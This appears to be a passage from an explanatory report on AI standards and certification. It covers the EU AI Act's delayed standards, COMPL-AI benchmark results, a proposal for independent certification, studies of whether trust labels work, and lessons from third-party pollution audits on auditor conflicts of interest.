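On 25 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested several ways it could press standards bodies to be more open. Her office publicised these suggestions on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

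The request deserves support because some of the committee's choices aren't purely technical. A standard for hiring software has to specify how large a gap between groups is tolerable, or who decides. The Commission argues that releasing draft material would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. That may justify withholding the drafts, which anyone can comment on anyway during a public consultation, but it is a weak reason to hide who employs the experts.

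### COMPL-AI: an early attempt to supply the tests

While the committee worked, researchers made their own attempt to turn the Act into measurements. In October 2024, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published *COMPL-AI Framework*. It translates six ethical principles behind the Act, which closely match the European expert group's list, into 18 technical requirements. It tests these with 27 benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1.

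The researchers tested 12 language models. Models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral averaged 0.75 or more, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89. But some models scored poorly in particular categories. On discriminatory output, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat 0.37. On resistance to prompts designed to hijack a model, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 and Mistral's 8x7B Instruct 0.38. The researchers concluded that developers had paid too little attention to robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found the existing benchmarks for these areas inadequate.

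The Act sets no pass mark for COMPL-AI, so a score of 0.46 does not mean that a model was 46% compliant. Most of Articles 9 to 15 also concern systems with a particular purpose, whereas COMPL-AI tested general models. A provider could build a fair hiring tool on a model with a poor score, for example by using the model only to extract dates from CVs. COMPL-AI is better evidence that researchers can devise tests for the Act's principles than that any product would pass or fail. The models it tested are also now old.

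Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare the terms in Article 15 of the Act with those that machine-learning researchers use, aiming to inform standards and benchmarks. The Commission has a code of practice that helps companies comply with the rules for general-purpose models, but following it doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for those models.

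### A proposal for independent certification

Buyers who don't want to wait for the Act, or who want more than a provider's assurances, could look for a voluntary certificate. The economic case for certificates starts from a problem George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose half of hiring tools are good and worth €100,000 to an employer, and the other half are poor and worth €40,000. An employer who can't tell them apart will pay about €70,000. If a good tool costs €80,000 to make, its maker loses money and leaves the market.

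In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies face this problem. In a survey they cite of 56 venture capital investors, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. They think voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and opposing lawyers.

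Their paper, which an organisation called the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, proposes independent certification with five design requirements:

1. The results are standardised, so that buyers can compare systems.
2. Certifiers evaluate the deployed system throughout its life, including its users and safeguards.
3. They measure benefits as well as risks.
4. The certifiers are independent of the AI industry.
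5. The result is a signal that buyers, investors and regulators can easily use.

The third and most unusual requirement is evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reviewed ten existing instruments, including the AI Act and NIST's framework, and found that none requires such evidence. Software that summarises colonoscopy reports could meet every legal requirement without helping any patients. To show a benefit, a hospital might randomly assign some patients' reports to the software and compare how many patients in each group got the right follow-up examination on time.

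Requiring evidence of benefit makes more sense when the person affected isn't the buyer. An employer will notice if hiring software saves money, but has less reason to find out whether it gives applicants a fairer chance. The same requirement would be excessive for a spelling checker, so it is sensible that the proposal would require the strongest evidence only at the higher levels of certification.

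The levels could, however, allow an AI system to earn a certificate despite a serious weakness. Papakonstantinou and colleagues take LEED, a rating system for green buildings, as one of their models because a building can earn a certificate without a perfect score on every criterion. An AI certificate would also need absolute minimums on some criteria, like the vetoes in the Vector Institute's framework.

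The paper's review of existing instruments should also be treated with some caution, since it was looking for gaps that the paper's own proposal could fill. It rates the AI Act as strong on assurance, which seems generous when most stand-alone products will need only the provider's own assessment. The proposal doesn't yet contain metrics or thresholds, so it describes what makes a good certifier more fully than what makes a good test.

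Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that buyers may ignore a certificate and choose on price or convenience. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customer data, which spread because large customers demanded it from their suppliers. A government could create similar demand for AI certificates through its own purchasing rules. Connecticut is instead creating a pilot programme, under a law its governor signed in June 2026, in which independent organisations will check AI systems against objectives that the state sets.

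### London and Washington

The UK has focused on the firms that do the testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecasts that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. But independent testing firms make up a fairly small part of the market.

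The roadmap set out plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI, along with an £11 million fund for new methods. Like Singapore's accreditation programme, these plans concern the competence of testers, not the quality of particular products. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026.

On 3 August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported the next day that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or when companies would start using them.

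Some secrecy is reasonable, since full publication could contaminate the tests or help attackers. But a government could still disclose which properties it tests, who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails. Without that information, outsiders told that a model had passed would not know the test or the threshold, and would have to rely entirely on the reputation of the government and the company.

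### Do labels change trust?

A certification label might raise people's trust in AI even if they know nothing about the test behind it. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others selected to resemble the wider population. In the survey, a label significantly increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, and the effect was larger in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection but did less to answer doubts about how well the AI worked.

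*In Seal We Trust?* (2024), a later experiment by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, found a weaker effect. Seals generally did not increase trust in an AI system, but they did among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Trust in the issuer may explain this difference, but the researchers could not randomly assign it, and people who trust institutions may differ in other ways. Participants most wanted seals that verified the system itself, although they understood these the least.

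These studies measure how much people trust systems, but not whether labels help them trust the right ones. That depends on how well the certifier separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose two certification schemes each assess the same 100 hiring tools, of which 70 are sound and 30 are not.

| | Strict scheme | Lenient scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tools certified | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Unsound tools certified | 3 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
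| Share of certified tools that are sound | 95% | 72% |

Under the strict scheme, an employer who buys a certified tool has a 95% chance of getting a sound one. Under the lenient scheme the chance is 72%, hardly better than the 70% for a tool picked at random. If the two labels look equally official, they could raise trust by the same amount.

A lenient label can be worse than useless. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The certificate was easy to get, and it was most valuable to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways.

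Business customers may not check the evidence behind a certificate either. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations used AI in their main work. Ten said they had to blindly trust other companies' compliance, and two wanted certificates to be based on measurable evidence. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so the proportions may not be typical. But the interviews suggest that even experienced buyers often can't check what they are told.

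A better experiment would vary the quality of the AI as well as the label. Researchers could give people advice from a sound system and an unsound one, label some of it, and count how often they followed wrong advice. If the strict scheme's label made people rely more on the sound system and less on the unsound one, their trust would be better placed as well as greater. The experiment should also check whether people who oversee a certified system relax and catch fewer of its mistakes.

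### When the tested company pays the tester

Certifiers need customers, and a company is unlikely to return to a certifier that failed its product. Two of the 15 professionals in McCormack and colleagues' study said that auditors faced financial pressure to approve compliance. Under the AI Act, notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess, but providers can usually choose which to hire.

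A company might also try several certifiers until one approved its system. If each had a 30% chance of passing an unsound system and they judged independently, a company that tried three would have about a 66% chance of getting a certificate. The Act guards against this by requiring providers to declare that they haven't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies to tell one another about refusals. A voluntary scheme would need a similar rule and could also publish the refusals.

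The best evidence on how to fix the payment problem comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

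An AI certification scheme could copy most of this. Every applicant would pay into a common fund, and the scheme would choose the tester. Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest related protections, including public disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, independent oversight, and regular checks that different certifiers reach the same result. They leave open who should pay.

To deter false certificates, a scheme needs frequent rechecks or large penalties. Suppose a false certificate earns a tester €20,000 in future business. If the scheme rechecks 5% of certificates and detects every false one it rechecks, the penalty must exceed €400,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If it rechecks 20%, the penalty must exceed €100,000.

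The harder problem is proving that a certificate is false. Repeated measurements of a chimney's emissions under the same conditions should give similar readings, but two honest AI testers may get different scores because they chose different settings. A certifier whose result failed a recheck could then blame the method. A scheme can't fairly punish testers for wrong results until it has tests that others can reproduce, so Europe's late standards are a problem for voluntary certificates too.
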